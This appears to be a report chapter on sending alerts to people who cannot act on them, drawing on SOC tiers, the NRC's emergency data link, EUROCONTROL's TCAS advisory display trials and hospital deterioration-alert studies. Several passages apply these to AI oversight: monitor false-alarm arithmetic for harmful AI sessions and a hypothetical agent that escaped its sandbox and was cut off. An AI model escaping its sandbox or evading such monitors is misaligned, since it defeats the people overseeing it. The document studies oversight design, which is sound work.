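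Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for intruders, work differently. Many divide their analysts into tiers. The first tier reads incoming alerts, closes the false ones and passes the rest to more experienced investigators. A first-tier analyst often lacks the authority to disconnect an infected server, and even the investigators may need the consent of the department that runs it. Some centres therefore agree on certain actions in advance, so that an analyst may isolate an employee's laptop immediately but must ask before touching the payment system.

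Like the safety reviewer, the first-tier analyst reads alerts about systems she isn't allowed to stop. But she decides whether to close each alert or pass it on, and someone is responsible for handling the ones she passes on. An AI company could give its reviewers the same role without letting them halt anything. The risk is that an analyst who wrongly closes an alert hides it from everyone above her, much as Anthropic's reviewers dismissed valid warnings as false positives. A second person checking a sample of closed alerts would catch some of these mistakes.

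### The regulator that watches but does not operate

Nuclear power is the main counterexample to the idea that only people who run a system should see its live signals. During an emergency at an American plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) receives readings directly from the plant's computer, while the licensed company continues to operate the reactor.

The NRC wanted this link because of Three Mile Island, where its headquarters had depended on telephone calls. On the third day of the accident, a helicopter measured radiation of 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a plant vent. Officials at headquarters had just estimated the same figure for people on the ground nearby. They took the reading as confirmation of their estimate and recommended an evacuation. NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie told colleagues that he and the governor of Pennsylvania were "operating almost totally in the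 blind".

Utilities feared that the agency's first proposal, the Nuclear Data Link, would lead distant officials to second-guess control-room staff, distract them with questions and blur who was in charge. The presidential commission on the accident had already concluded that the licence holder should manage the plant in all circumstances. In the NRC's authorisation act for 1982 and 1983, Congress limited the project to a small prototype and told the agency to study what its role in an accident should be.

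In 1991 the NRC made a more limited version, the Emergency Response Data System, compulsory. It sends selected readings on the reactor core, cooling, containment building, radioactive releases and weather every 15 to 60 seconds. The plant must switch it on within an hour of declaring an "alert" (the second-lowest of four emergency classes) or a more serious emergency. The NRC argued that reading figures over the telephone took too long and introduced errors.

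The NRC can use these data to follow the accident, check the plant's advice to state officials about sheltering and evacuation, and offer its own advice. It leaves the controls to the plant's operators, though it can issue a formal order in an extreme case.

The NRC has a reserve power and its own work to do with the information, so it is not quite a view-only reader. Its example counts against a rule that only operators may see live data, but it gives much less support to sending alerts to people who have no task to perform with them. Nobody knows how much the link would help in a serious accident, because the United States has not had one since 1979.

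### What ten extra readers cost

The NRC's link stays off until a plant declares an emergency, but an AI company's monitors can produce alerts every day. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI sessions a day, one of which is harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The average number of alerts a day is then:

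1 × 0.90 + 9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50.9

Fewer than 2% of these 51 alerts are true (0.9 / 50.9 ≈ 1.8%). Harmful sessions are so rare that false alarms far outnumber true ones, even though both error rates look acceptable.

Fifty-one alerts in a day is far below what a refinery would count as an alarm flood. However, a refinery alarm should come with a defined response, while a monitor alert may require someone to read a long log. If each log takes five minutes, one person needs over four hours to read all 51. Copying every alert to ten view-only readers would add about 42 hours of staff time a day if they all read the logs.

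The estimate of what the company gets in return uses the success and error rates from the earlier illustration for both the decider and a reader with an escalation right. It also assumes that the decider dismisses every false alert, that the ten readers notice problems independently, and that several objections to the same decision persuade him no more often than one.

| | One view-only reader | Ten view-only readers |
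|---|---|---|
| Extra reading time | 4.2 hours a day | 42 hours a day |
| Correct objections | One every 11 days | About one a day |
| Mistaken objections | 2.5 a day | 25 a day |
| Extra harmful sessions acted on | One every 37 days | One every 19 days |

Ten readers spend ten times as much time reading as one and rescue only twice as many alerts. Even that doubling is an overestimate, because the readers' blind spots would overlap. The decider also receives about 26 objections a day, only one of which is right, a far worse ratio than in the earlier illustration. If the readers had no right to escalate, they would spend the same time reading and rescue almost nothing. The calculation also omits alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or not at all after many needless alarms, and which could lower everyone's performance.

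Improving the monitor would change these figures more than shortening the list of recipients. If the company cut the false alarm rate to 0.05% without missing more harmful sessions, it would have about six alerts a day, roughly 15% of them true, and ten readers would spend about five hours in total on them. OpenAI's automated investigators, which examine a flagged case before any person sees it, could reduce false alarms in this way. But a stricter filter may also discard the one harmful session, and then neither the decider nor the ten readers would see an alert for it.

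## Simulator experiments: collision alerts shown to air traffic controllers

Aviation researchers have compared how the same people do the same job with and without seeing an alert they have no authority to act on. This comparison is still missing for AI. The alert warns pilots of a possible collision. While the pilots respond to it, air traffic controllers must not redirect their aircraft, and in many control rooms the controllers learn of the alert only if a pilot radios them. EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, tested what happens when the controllers' screens also show the alert.

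Unlike the safety reviewer, who has no means of halting the agent, controllers can radio pilots who are used to obeying them. They lack only permission to intervene, so the main danger is that controllers who don't know about the alert will intervene when they should not.

### The advisory and the rule

Large aircraft carry an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), usually a version called TCAS. Belgocontrol, Belgium's air traffic control provider, explains how it works in *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017). The equipment sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, then uses the distance and altitude to estimate whether and when that aircraft will come too close.

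If a collision seems possible, the pilots usually first get a traffic advisory, which shows them where the other aircraft is. Then, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, they get a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. If both aircraft carry the system, the two computers coordinate so that their advisories are compatible. An advisory can strengthen, weaken or reverse as the encounter develops.

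This coordination fails if one crew obeys its advisory and the other obeys a controller. Pilots must therefore follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, has matching rules for controllers, which EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) reprints as they stood in September 2006. Once a pilot has reported a manoeuvre caused by an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot announces a return to the clearance, meaning the route and altitude the controller had authorised. The controller should still tell pilots about other traffic where appropriate.

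Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to comply with an advisory, the rules also relieve the controller of responsibility for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre directly affects. That responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges that the aircraft has resumed its clearance, or when the crew accepts a new one.

In an emergency, pilots fly the aircraft before they report to controllers. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025), an article in an online aviation safety reference, cites studies from 2009 in which pilots reported half of all advisories within 16 seconds. They reported only 48% of those that told them to climb or descend. An article in EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, HindSight (2008), cites Swiss incident reports for 1999 to 2003 in which pilots reported 28% of advisories correctly and in time, and never reported another 28%. The closest approach can come as little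 as 15 seconds after an advisory, so even a fairly prompt report can arrive too late.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were on crossing tracks at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Why Display TCAS Resolution Advisories at Controller Working Positions* (Licu, 2015) describes what followed. The controller told the Tu-154's crew to descend, and they kept descending even though TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The 757's crew also descended, following their own TCAS advisory. The aircraft collided, killing everyone on board both. TCAS could in principle have reversed its advisories, but a known flaw prevented this while the predicted vertical gap between the aircraft stayed below 100 feet.

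The German investigators recommended that ICAO start developing a way to send advisories automatically to air traffic control. Aviation specialists call this *RA downlink*. In 2001, after an incident in Copenhagen, Danish investigators had suggested considering something similar. In *ACAS Improvements* (2003), IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, asked ICAO to let controllers see whether an aircraft had an active advisory.

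FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, wrote that such a link might have prevented the collision. That is possible, but the Tu-154's crew were already following the controller's instruction when the climb advisory came, so a display could only have affected what the controller did next. It might have stopped him from repeating the instruction. It would also have shown him that an aircraft descending on his orders had been advised to climb, and he would have had to decide whether he was allowed to mention it. According to FlightGlobal, the 757's pilot did tell the controller that he was descending on an advisory, but a display might still have helped because a symbol stays visible after a radio message ends.

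### Watching recorded traffic

EUROCONTROL's first experiment, RADE-1, took place in November 2003. *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (Dehn, 2009) describes how 30 controllers from ten European control centres watched replays of traffic in which advisories occurred. The setup imitated on-the-job training, where an instructor watches a trainee work. One version of the screen hid the advisories, and three others displayed them in different ways. The researchers tested what the controllers understood and used eye-tracking to see where they looked.

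With the display, the controllers knew better which advisories the pilots had received. They did not better understand the geometry of the conflict or how the traffic would develop, and the eye-tracking data showed no significant differences between the screens. Most of them still thought the display was useful and expected it to reduce contradictory instructions. They also wanted it for information only, without any new duty to act.

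These participants were closer than working controllers are to overseers who can only view alerts, because nobody can redirect recorded traffic. Seeing the alert told them little beyond the alert itself. But the experiment could not show whether the display prevents bad instructions, because the participants gave none.

### Controlling simulated traffic

RADE-2A, which ran from October to December 2005 at EUROCONTROL's centre in Brétigny, France, let controllers direct the aircraft. Twelve controllers worked in six pairs. In each run, an executive controller spoke to the pilots and kept aircraft apart while a planning controller coordinated with neighbouring sectors. Each pair completed eight runs averaging about half an hour, four with advisories on the screen and four without. The people playing the pilots reported the advisory at once in half the runs of each kind and waited until the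 danger was over in the rest.

Getting experienced controllers into near-collisions took some contrivance. Most of the people playing pilots were current or former controllers, and they watched the traffic for chances to cause one. They might fly an aircraft through its assigned altitude, distract the controllers with requests, or climb quickly towards an altitude just below another aircraft. Fast climbs and descents of this last kind produced 25 of the 48 advisories, and mistakes by pilots, controllers or both produced the other 23.

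| Outcome | With the display (24 runs) | Without it (24 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory clearances | 0 | 2 |
| Runs in which aircraft lost separation after the advisory | 8 | 8 |
| Runs in which controllers gave traffic information | 5 | 12 |
| Slow or wrong answers to unrelated pilot requests | 5 | 7 |

The contradictory clearances matter most because the same kind of conflict contributed to the Überlingen collision. In both clearances, the controller was trying to keep an aircraft away from a third one that its advisory had sent it towards.

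The first began when an aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude. A second aircraft, level at 29,000 feet, received an advisory to climb, which put it on course for a third at 30,000 feet. The second aircraft's pilot reported the advisory 17 seconds after it began. The controller, now aware of the advisory, told the pilot about the third aircraft and still instructed him to go back down to 29,000 feet. Once the first aircraft was out of the way, TCAS advised the second aircraft's crew to descend.

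The second case is closer to what the display is meant to prevent. An aircraft climbing quickly to 31,000 feet triggered a climb advisory for another at 32,000 feet. About ten seconds later, the controller saw the upper aircraft rising towards a third at 33,000 feet and told it to stay at 32,000. The pilot did not report the advisory until 23 seconds after it began, so the controller had no way of knowing about it when giving the instruction.

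Only one of the two mistakes happened because the controller didn't know about the advisory. EUROCONTROL doubts that either would have happened in the same way with the display, though this is a guess about two events. A symbol on the screen might have reminded the first controller of a report he had just heard.

Two against none is also weak evidence statistically. Suppose the display makes no difference, and two of the 48 runs were going to contain a contradictory clearance whatever the screens showed. The chance that both would fall among the 24 runs without the display is:

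24/48 × 23/47 ≈ 0.24

Chance alone would put both mistakes in the half of the experiment without the display about a quarter of the time, and in the same half, whichever it was, about 49% of the time. A convincing result would need many more runs. If controllers contradict an advisory in one run in twelve without the display and never with it, it would take about 120 runs, split evenly, to produce five such mistakes on average. Chance would put all five in the half without the display only about 3% of the time.

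EUROCONTROL acknowledged that the numbers were too small to tell an effect from random variation, but later accounts were less careful. Dehn wrote in HindSight that the display had "decreased the number of contradictory clearances". SKYbrary likewise cites the simulations as evidence that the display can make such clearances less likely.

The simulation may have understated how often controllers break the rule in ordinary work, because the researchers had reminded the participants of it beforehand. The participants also saw an advisory in every run, whereas real controllers rarely see one. People who can interpret a display after a week of practice may be confused by it when it appears once in several years.

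### Memory, attention and silence

After each run, both controllers took a ten-item test on the encounter, which included questions about which aircraft were involved and what each advisory required. Across all runs, the display made no significant difference to their scores. They scored significantly higher with the display when a mistake by a pilot or controller had caused the advisory (p = 0.02), but not when a fast climb or descent had caused it.

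EUROCONTROL's explanation is that the display helps people who have partly lost track of the traffic, which is more likely after a mistake. This would also explain why the display did so little for the RADE-1 participants, who were only watching. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not assign the causes at random. Several questions also asked about the advisory itself, so part of the improvement may just be people remembering what the screen had shown them.

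Critics of the display had feared *cognitive tunnelling*, in which controllers focus on the advisory and neglect everyone else. To test for it, the people playing the pilots made an unrelated request, such as a change of altitude, as soon as the encounter ended. Controllers answered more than four-fifths of the 80 scored requests correctly and promptly. They gave slightly fewer slow or wrong replies with the display, but the test was too easy to reveal a modest loss of attention.

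The number of separation losses supports the same conclusion. It was equal in the two conditions, and every loss involved an aircraft that had received an advisory, so neither group of runs shows controllers losing control of the rest of the sector. EUROCONTROL had also hoped that the display would help controllers plan for the aftermath, but the equal numbers don't support this. Controllers' ratings of their workload also did not differ between the two conditions.

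The most awkward result was that controllers gave traffic information, which the rule still allowed, in only 5 runs with the display, compared with 12 without it (p = 0.04). EUROCONTROL had planned to treat traffic information as a sign of good performance, but during the experiment its researchers came to think that extra radio calls could distract a busy crew, and that people who share the same information may need to talk less.

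They may be right, but controllers who saw the advisory may instead have taken it as a signal to withdraw altogether, and stopped doing something useful that they were still permitted to do. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct. Anyone designing a view-only alert for an AI overseer should at least consider the second, and state on the alert what the reader may still do.

In January 2006, EUROCONTROL tried the same design in the busier airspace around airports. Its *RADE-2T Experimental Report* (2007) describes an initial experiment with four controllers, too few to settle the questions that the earlier experiment with twelve had left open.

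### An alert that tells its reader not to act

In the interviews after RADE-2A, one pair of controllers said a warning usually means somebody must act, whereas this one means they must not. They thought controllers would need proper training to read it that way.

By the engineering definition, a collision alert that a controller has no authority to act on is hardly an alarm. Showing it can still be valuable, because a controller who has not seen it may give a harmful instruction during ordinary work.

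An AI company could use alerts in the same way. Suppose its security team has cut an agent off from the network to study how it got out of its sandbox. An engineer who keeps systems running notices the lost connection and restores it, as her job normally requires. This can ruin the investigation, even though she has no authority over it. An alert with an instruction not to reconnect the agent would prevent this, and she would not need any power over the agent or have to judge whether it is dangerous.

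This reason for sharing an alert applies only to people who could interfere with the response. The safety reviewer can't restart or reconnect anything, so the experience of air traffic control gives her employer little reason to send her the alert. A company could therefore send the alert only to employees who might unknowingly undo the response.

People who see such an alert also need to know when it no longer applies. The display in RADE-2A showed when an advisory began but had no symbol for "clear of conflict", the message telling pilots the danger has passed, so controllers still had to wait for a pilot's report before taking charge again. An engineer told not to reconnect an agent would similarly need to know who will lift the restriction, or she may leave the system switched off long after the investigation ends.

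### Late, false and misleading advisories

A display meant to prevent contradictory instructions can cause them if it is out of date. When an advisory reverses, for example, the controller's screen might show "climb" for a few seconds after the crew has been told to descend, according to SKYbrary, which adds that everything else on a radar screen is slightly late too. But according to preliminary results from a computer model that the British company QinetiQ prepared for EUROCONTROL (2007), the information would arrive early enough in safety-critical situations to keep controllers from intervening when they should not.

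False advisories are a harder concern to dismiss. A controller's screen may occasionally show an advisory that no pilot has received. Engineers can filter these out, but a strict filter might also remove a real advisory, and a loose one would let many false ones through. RADE-2A included no false or missing advisories, so its favourable results apply to a display without these errors.

Even genuine advisories can mislead controllers. Auld (2015) writes in *Why TCAS Downlinking Is a Bad Idea* that about two-thirds of the advisories monitored in busy European and North American airspace occur as aircraft level off after a climb or descent. Most of these do not require pilots to depart from their clearance, so the controller's duties stay the same even though the screen shows what looks like an emergency. Some RADE-2A participants considered these nuisance alerts and worried that they would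 make controllers less sensitive to serious ones. Since November 2007, pilots have had to report only advisories that make them leave their clearance, and Dehn suggested showing controllers only those advisories.

The most serious objection to showing controllers these advisories is that they may wrongly believe responsibility has passed to the pilots. The screen shows the TCAS advisory the crew received, but not whether the crew is following it. If the pilots ignore the advisory and keep to their clearance, the controller is still responsible for separating them from other traffic. A controller who assumes otherwise may do nothing, leaving nobody to keep the aircraft apart.

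Dehn accepted this as a valid concern but argued in HindSight that the problem exists with or without the display. That is only partly convincing, because the display changes what controllers do. Without it, a controller who has heard nothing from the crew will keep giving instructions, which is right if the crew is ignoring the advisory and dangerous if the crew is following it. The display makes controllers less likely to instruct a crew that is following its advisory, but also less likely to instruct one that is ignoring it. Which effect matters more depends on how often pilots ignore their advisories, and RADE-2A did not vary that.

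Some participants also foresaw being blamed if a pilot failed to follow an advisory and the controller, who could see this on the screen, said nothing because the rule seemed to require silence. An inquiry might then ask why the controller had not reminded the pilot. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the controller would be blamed for obeying a restriction on using power they really had.

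### The controllers' federation and EUROCONTROL's reply

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) opposed sending any advisories to the ground. Auld, then its executive vice-president for technical matters, set out its policy in 2015. If the authorities made the display compulsory, the federation would accept it only on six conditions:

- Controllers' legal responsibilities are clear and unambiguous.
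- The advisory reaches the ground without delay.
- Control systems can process it and show it to the right controllers.
- It works alongside all the warning systems on the ground.
- Nuisance and false alerts are as rare as possible.
- ACAS remains only a safety net, the last defence after ordinary control has failed.

Auld's best argument is that a pilot's spoken report gives the controller information that an automatic message on the display doesn't. The report confirms that the advisory is real, that the crew is following it, and that the aircraft is leaving its clearance. He also argues that informing more people about a last-second warning creates more chances for confusion, especially if one controller can see the advisory and a colleague in the next sector can't.

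He also thought the display had become less necessary because controllers and pilots had become better at following the rules. That claim is less secure, since he concedes in the same article that controllers sometimes still intervene after a pilot has reported an advisory. He preferred other improvements, such as Airbus's system for having the autopilot fly the advisory, and another system that prevents many advisories by slowing aircraft before they level off.

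Licu, who headed a safety unit at EUROCONTROL, put the opposite case in the same issue of *HindSight*. In his reading, neither the controllers' nor the pilots' federation was opposed as long as roles and responsibilities were clear. He described three ways of handling the display:

| Approach | What the controller may conclude from the display | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| For information only | That an advisory exists, with no change in duties | A court might later ask why the controller did not use the information |
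| Same as a pilot's report | That the duty to separate the aircraft has ended | The crew may have a good reason not to follow the advisory |
| No display | Nothing until the pilot speaks | A court might ask why the provider withheld available information |

Licu acknowledged that the earlier studies had not demonstrated convincing benefits. He based his case for the display partly on controllers' better awareness of the traffic and partly on the legal risk to an air traffic control provider of hiding information it already has. The legal argument is about protecting the provider and does not show that the display protects passengers. Licu also admitted that a provider could be blamed after a collision either for having the information or for not having it.

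The federation's objection is strongest against treating the display as equivalent to a pilot's report. It is weaker against an information-only display, which leaves existing duties in place and may still stop a controller from sending an aircraft the wrong way. But controllers would then have to see a dramatic warning without naturally concluding that their duties had changed. Training might achieve that, though RADE-2A's participants already disagreed about whether the display should change those duties. Three of the six pairs wanted the controller's responsibility to end only when the pilot reported, while the other three were willing to let the display end it.

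### A duty to refrain

The legal services of EUROCONTROL and of DFS, Germany's air traffic control provider, addressed this disagreement in a joint assessment, *TCAS RA Display to Controllers*. They first considered what it means for a controller to be "responsible" for keeping aircraft apart. They concluded that the word has a legal meaning as well as describing who does which task, so the rule helps to determine who must answer for an accident.

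They then point out that a duty can require someone not to act. Controllers normally have a duty to issue instructions that keep aircraft apart. After a pilot reports an advisory, controllers have a duty not to issue instructions to that aircraft, and they are equally responsible in law for observing it. Losing the authority to act therefore replaces one obligation with another that the controller can meet.

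The lawyers explain the change through reliance. Pilots under a controller's direction depend on the controller's instructions, but once they follow an advisory they depend on TCAS instead. In the lawyers' view, a controller can't be liable for failing to perform a service on which nobody is relying at that moment. (Liability for alerts more generally is a matter for the later discussion of law.)

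The existing rule released controllers from responsibility for aircraft "affected" by a manoeuvre. It did not make clear whether this included aircraft that had received no advisory, which could then briefly have neither a controller nor TCAS protecting them. The assessment recommends limiting the release to aircraft with an advisory. In the second RADE-2A case, this would leave the controller responsible for the third aircraft at 33,000 feet unless it also received an advisory. The controller could protect that aircraft only by moving it, because they could not move the one climbing towards it.

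The lawyers tentatively proposed new wording for a future with RA downlink. The controller would stop being responsible for separating an aircraft "once informed of an RA", and would have to leave its path alone until informed that it was clear of conflict. They chose "informed" so that the rule would cover a message on the screen as well as a pilot's report.

This would give controllers a clear point when their duties change. It would also protect a controller who stays silent after seeing an advisory, which addresses one of the RADE-2A participants' fears. However, it makes Auld's objection more pressing, because a false advisory, or one the crew ignores, would end the controller's duty to separate the aircraft even though the pilots had not taken over. The wording would work best with a display that reliably confirms what the crew is doing, which the RADE-2A display could not do.

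An AI company could adopt the more modest part of the proposal. Under its rules, when an engineer received a "do not reconnect" alert, her only responsibility for the agent would be to leave it alone, which is within her control. The company would still have to make sure that someone else had taken charge before the alert released her from her usual duties.

### Who displays advisories now

EUROCONTROL finished its feasibility study in 2007. According to SKYbrary, the study concluded that the display was technically possible and might improve safety, but that there was too little data to measure the benefit. Manufacturers nevertheless began including the function in control systems as standard, so providers had to decide whether to switch it on.

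By April 2015, several providers had chosen to show advisories to their controllers, in varying detail, while the United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority had asked the country's provider not to use the function. Licu wrote that year that all the early adopters he knew of used it for information only, because ICAO had acknowledged in its rules that controllers might see advisories but had included no procedure for using them.

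SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller working* (2014) reports later simulations in Langen, Germany, by the European Union's air traffic modernisation programme. They confirmed that the display was feasible, but could not establish the best procedure or whether the display improved safety. The researchers collected no quantitative results because the simulator could not reproduce authentic advisories.

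Practice still seems to be divided. According to SKYbrary's article, last revised in March 2025, some providers show advisories on controllers' screens, though controllers typically still learn of them from pilots. Licu reported that controllers who had used the display did not particularly feel they needed it, but almost none wanted to lose it. This suggests that people can work comfortably with an alert they must not act on, though it does not show how many collisions the display would prevent.

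## Hospital studies: alerts sent to staff with and without authority to treat

EUROCONTROL's researchers had to stage near-collisions, but hospitals can study real cases because some patients get worse every day. A hospital can send alerts to some staff, withhold them from others and compare how many patients die.

The alerts in these studies warn that a patient on an ordinary ward may soon need intensive care. A nurse who receives one can examine the patient, check vital signs more often and call for help, but usually needs a doctor to order drugs or a transfer. The nurse is expected to act but may be unable to do enough, unlike an air traffic controller, who has to hold back after seeing a collision advisory.

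Studies can test the value of the information by comparing an alert sent to someone with little authority with no alert. To test what authority adds, they can compare the same alert sent to someone with little authority and to someone who can order treatment. Both comparisons matter, but most studies make only one or mix them together.

### Alerts to charge nurses

The clearest test of information alone took place in 2011 at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, a large teaching hospital in St. Louis. *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration in Patients* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that estimated each patient's chance of needing intensive care from 36 kinds of routine data, such as breathing rate, oxygen level and blood pressure. The researchers ranked eight medical wards by how many alerts each would have produced in the past, grouped them into four pairs and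 chose one ward from each pair at random.

On the chosen wards, the program paged the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift. On the other four, it stored the alerts and showed them to nobody. (The paper's abstract calls this a crossover study, in which the wards would have swapped places partway through, but its methods section describes no swap.)

The charge nurses had instructions to assess the patient and telephone the responsible doctor, or to call the *rapid response team* if the patient already seemed to be deteriorating badly. This team is a small group of staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient is in trouble. The nurses therefore had an escalation right, which the safety reviewer lacks.

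The alerts picked out patients in danger. About 10.4% of patients with an alert died in hospital, compared with 1.2% of the rest, and the alert typically came eight hours before a death. But sending the alert to nurses made no detectable difference to mortality. Among patients who triggered an alert, 10.6% died on the wards where the nurse received it and 10.1% on the wards where nobody did.

Bailey and colleagues did not check whether the nurses made the calls or whether the calls changed anyone's treatment, so the trial measured neither of the reader's two numbers in the earlier catch-rate formula. The nurses may not have called, the doctors may not have come, or the patients may have received more treatment that did not save them.

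The alerts may also have told the nurses little they didn't know, though the evidence on this is mixed. Bailey and colleagues cite a Belgian survey in which nurses were often unaware that their patients were deteriorating before a crisis. But *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, the protocol for a later trial, notes that nurses' worry often comes before any obvious change in vital signs.

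The result is also less precise than it looks. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the effect of the alerts between a death rate 1.9 percentage points lower and one 3.0 points higher (a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well). That range includes a reduction of nearly one death in five. The true range is wider, because the study randomized eight wards rather than individual patients, and patients on the same ward share nurses and doctors.

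### False alerts in development and in use

About 85% of the patients with alerts never went to intensive care, and a nurse who sees that pattern may start to take the pages less seriously. Bailey and colleagues had tried to prevent this by setting the threshold high enough to produce only one or two alerts per ward per day. At that threshold, the program would miss about 60% of the patients who later needed intensive care.

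In development, the chosen threshold flagged 2.4% of patients who did not need intensive care. In the trial, it flagged 10.4% of such patients. A likely reason is that the researchers had tuned the program on a single day of data for each patient. On the wards, the program calculated a new score whenever new data arrived and sent an alert if any score crossed the threshold, so a longer stay created more chances for a false alert.

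An AI company could make the same mistake. If it measures a monitor's false alarm rate on single actions and then runs the monitor on every action in a task lasting hours, the monitor will flag a much higher share of harmless sessions than the measured rate.

### Alerts to the rapid response team

The St. Louis researchers suspected that their alerts had failed because no specific response followed them. In 2013 they ran a second trial with the same program, also on eight medical units of Barnes-Jewish Hospital, and sent the alerts to the rapid response team. This time a computer randomised individual patients as they triggered an alert, sending the alert to the team for half of them and hiding it from all clinical staff for the other half. *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for 571 patients.

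The team consisted of a nurse, a doctor in the second or third year of specialist training and a respiratory therapist. The nurse, who had no other clinical duties, received the alert on a mobile phone and was supposed to respond within 20 minutes. After examining the patient, she decided the next step with the team's doctor or the patient's own doctors. They could leave the patient's care unchanged, increase monitoring, move the patient to intensive care or call for emergency resuscitation. The nurse still shared her authority, but her team included a doctor who could order treatment.

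| | Alerts to charge nurses, 2011 | Alerts to the rapid response team, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers randomised | Eight wards | 571 patients |
| Alerted patients (alert sent / withheld) | 1,194 / 1,159 | 286 / 285 |
| Moved to intensive care | 16.1% / 14.3% | 17.8% / 18.2% |
| Died in hospital | 10.6% / 10.1% | 7.3% / 7.7% |
| Median hospital stay | 7.1 / 6.9 days | 4.5 / 5.3 days |

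Sending the alerts to people with more authority did not detectably reduce deaths or transfers either. Hospital stays were shorter by about a day on average (8.4 days against 9.4, p = 0.038). That could be a real benefit, but the paper compares seven outcomes and only this one reached statistical significance. If the alerts had no effect at all and the seven outcomes were independent, at least one would still look significant about 30% of the time:

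1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

The alerts modestly changed what staff did. The team's nurse contacted the patient's own doctor about 29% of the patients whose alerts she received, compared with about 20% of those whose alerts the computer hid. More patients in the first group had their blood oxygen monitored (7% against 2%). Fewer received new antibiotics (32% against 42%), a difference Kollef and colleagues could not explain.

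Patients in the hidden-alert group still had access to the team because ward nurses could call it whenever they were worried. Nurses had also become much more willing to call, and calls from these units rose from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012. Both groups were on the same wards with the same nurses, so the trial tested what alerts added to nurse calls, which already worked fairly well.

The trial was also designed to detect only a large effect, a fall in intensive care transfers from 20% of patients to 12%. Kollef and colleagues later doubted whether transfers were a good measure, since an early transfer may be what a patient needs. A company that judged its alerts by the number of paused runs would have the same problem, because more pauses could mean either more dangerous behaviour or better oversight.

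If the charge nurses' alerts in the first trial failed only because the nurses could not order treatment, the same alerts should have done noticeably better in the second trial, where they went to a team that could. The second trial found no such improvement, although 571 patients are too few to rule one out. The program may have flagged too many patients who were in no danger, or faster treatment may not have been able to help those who were.

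### Why comparing the two trials does not test routing

The difference in death rates between the two trials may not be due to who received the alerts. Of the patients whose alerts went to charge nurses, 10.6% died, compared with 7.3% of those whose alerts went to the rapid response team, a rate almost a third lower.

However, deaths also fell among patients whose alerts nobody saw, from 10.1% in 2011 to 7.7% in 2013, so something else had changed at the hospital or among its patients. *Mortality and Length of Stay Trends* (Kollef, Heard and colleagues, 2016) found that mortality on eight general medicine units fell year by year through 2014.

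A fairer method is to measure each alert against its own control group and then compare the two effects:

(7.3 − 7.7) − (10.6 − 10.1) = −0.9

By this estimate, sending alerts to the team instead of the charge nurse prevented about nine deaths per thousand alerted patients. The 95% interval runs from roughly 60 fewer deaths per thousand to 40 more, so the estimate provides almost no evidence about which recipient is better.

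Even a clear difference would not show that authority had caused it, because the charge nurse had a ward to run and the team's nurse had no other patients. The team also had a 20-minute deadline, and the charge nurses apparently had none. A company that moved its alerts from a busy reviewer to a dedicated response team with a deadline would likewise change authority, workload and deadline at once, so it could not tell which had helped.

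A proper test of routing would randomly assign each alert to the nurse or the team and give both the same deadline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 alerted patients in each group. The eight units in St. Louis had 571 alerted patients in just under four months, and at that rate the trial would take about three and a half years.

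### Sending alerts past the ward nurse

Other hospitals have changed who receives alerts, though not in randomised trials, and they had reason to make the change because the step from a nurse noticing a problem to a team arriving often fails. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* reports that staff at one hospital had fully followed the escalation rules in only 12 of 144 serious adverse events, and had monitored the patient late in 81% of them. All of these cases ended badly, so the rules probably worked more often overall. Still, the nurses in these cases had the right, and even the duty, to escalate, and help often came late or not at all.

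Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, studied a Riyadh hospital that stopped relying on ward nurses to alert its rapid response team. At first, nurses measured vital signs, calculated a warning score by hand and called the team if the score was high. Later, a wireless network sent the measurements and scores straight to the team. Resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per thousand patient-days (p = 0.01), and patients went home sooner.

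*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) followed two ward areas in Britain before and after a system began relaying abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). Samsung Medical Center in Seoul went further and used a warning score to call the emergency team automatically. According to *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score*, this shortened the time between an abnormal reading and the call, and patients on the general ward had better outcomes.

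All of these studies compare an earlier period with a later one, and the St. Louis wards show how much mortality can change in two years for other reasons. The hospitals in Riyadh and Wales also changed how staff measured patients as well as who was told the results. A machine that always takes the readings and adds up the scores might have helped just as much if it had alerted the ward nurse.

The studies support fairly well the narrower conclusion that an automatic call reaches the team sooner than one a nurse has to decide to make. They give no reason to keep the alert from the nurse. An AI company could similarly send each serious alert directly to the people who can halt a run, with a copy to the safety reviewer, so that they don't have to rely on her note.

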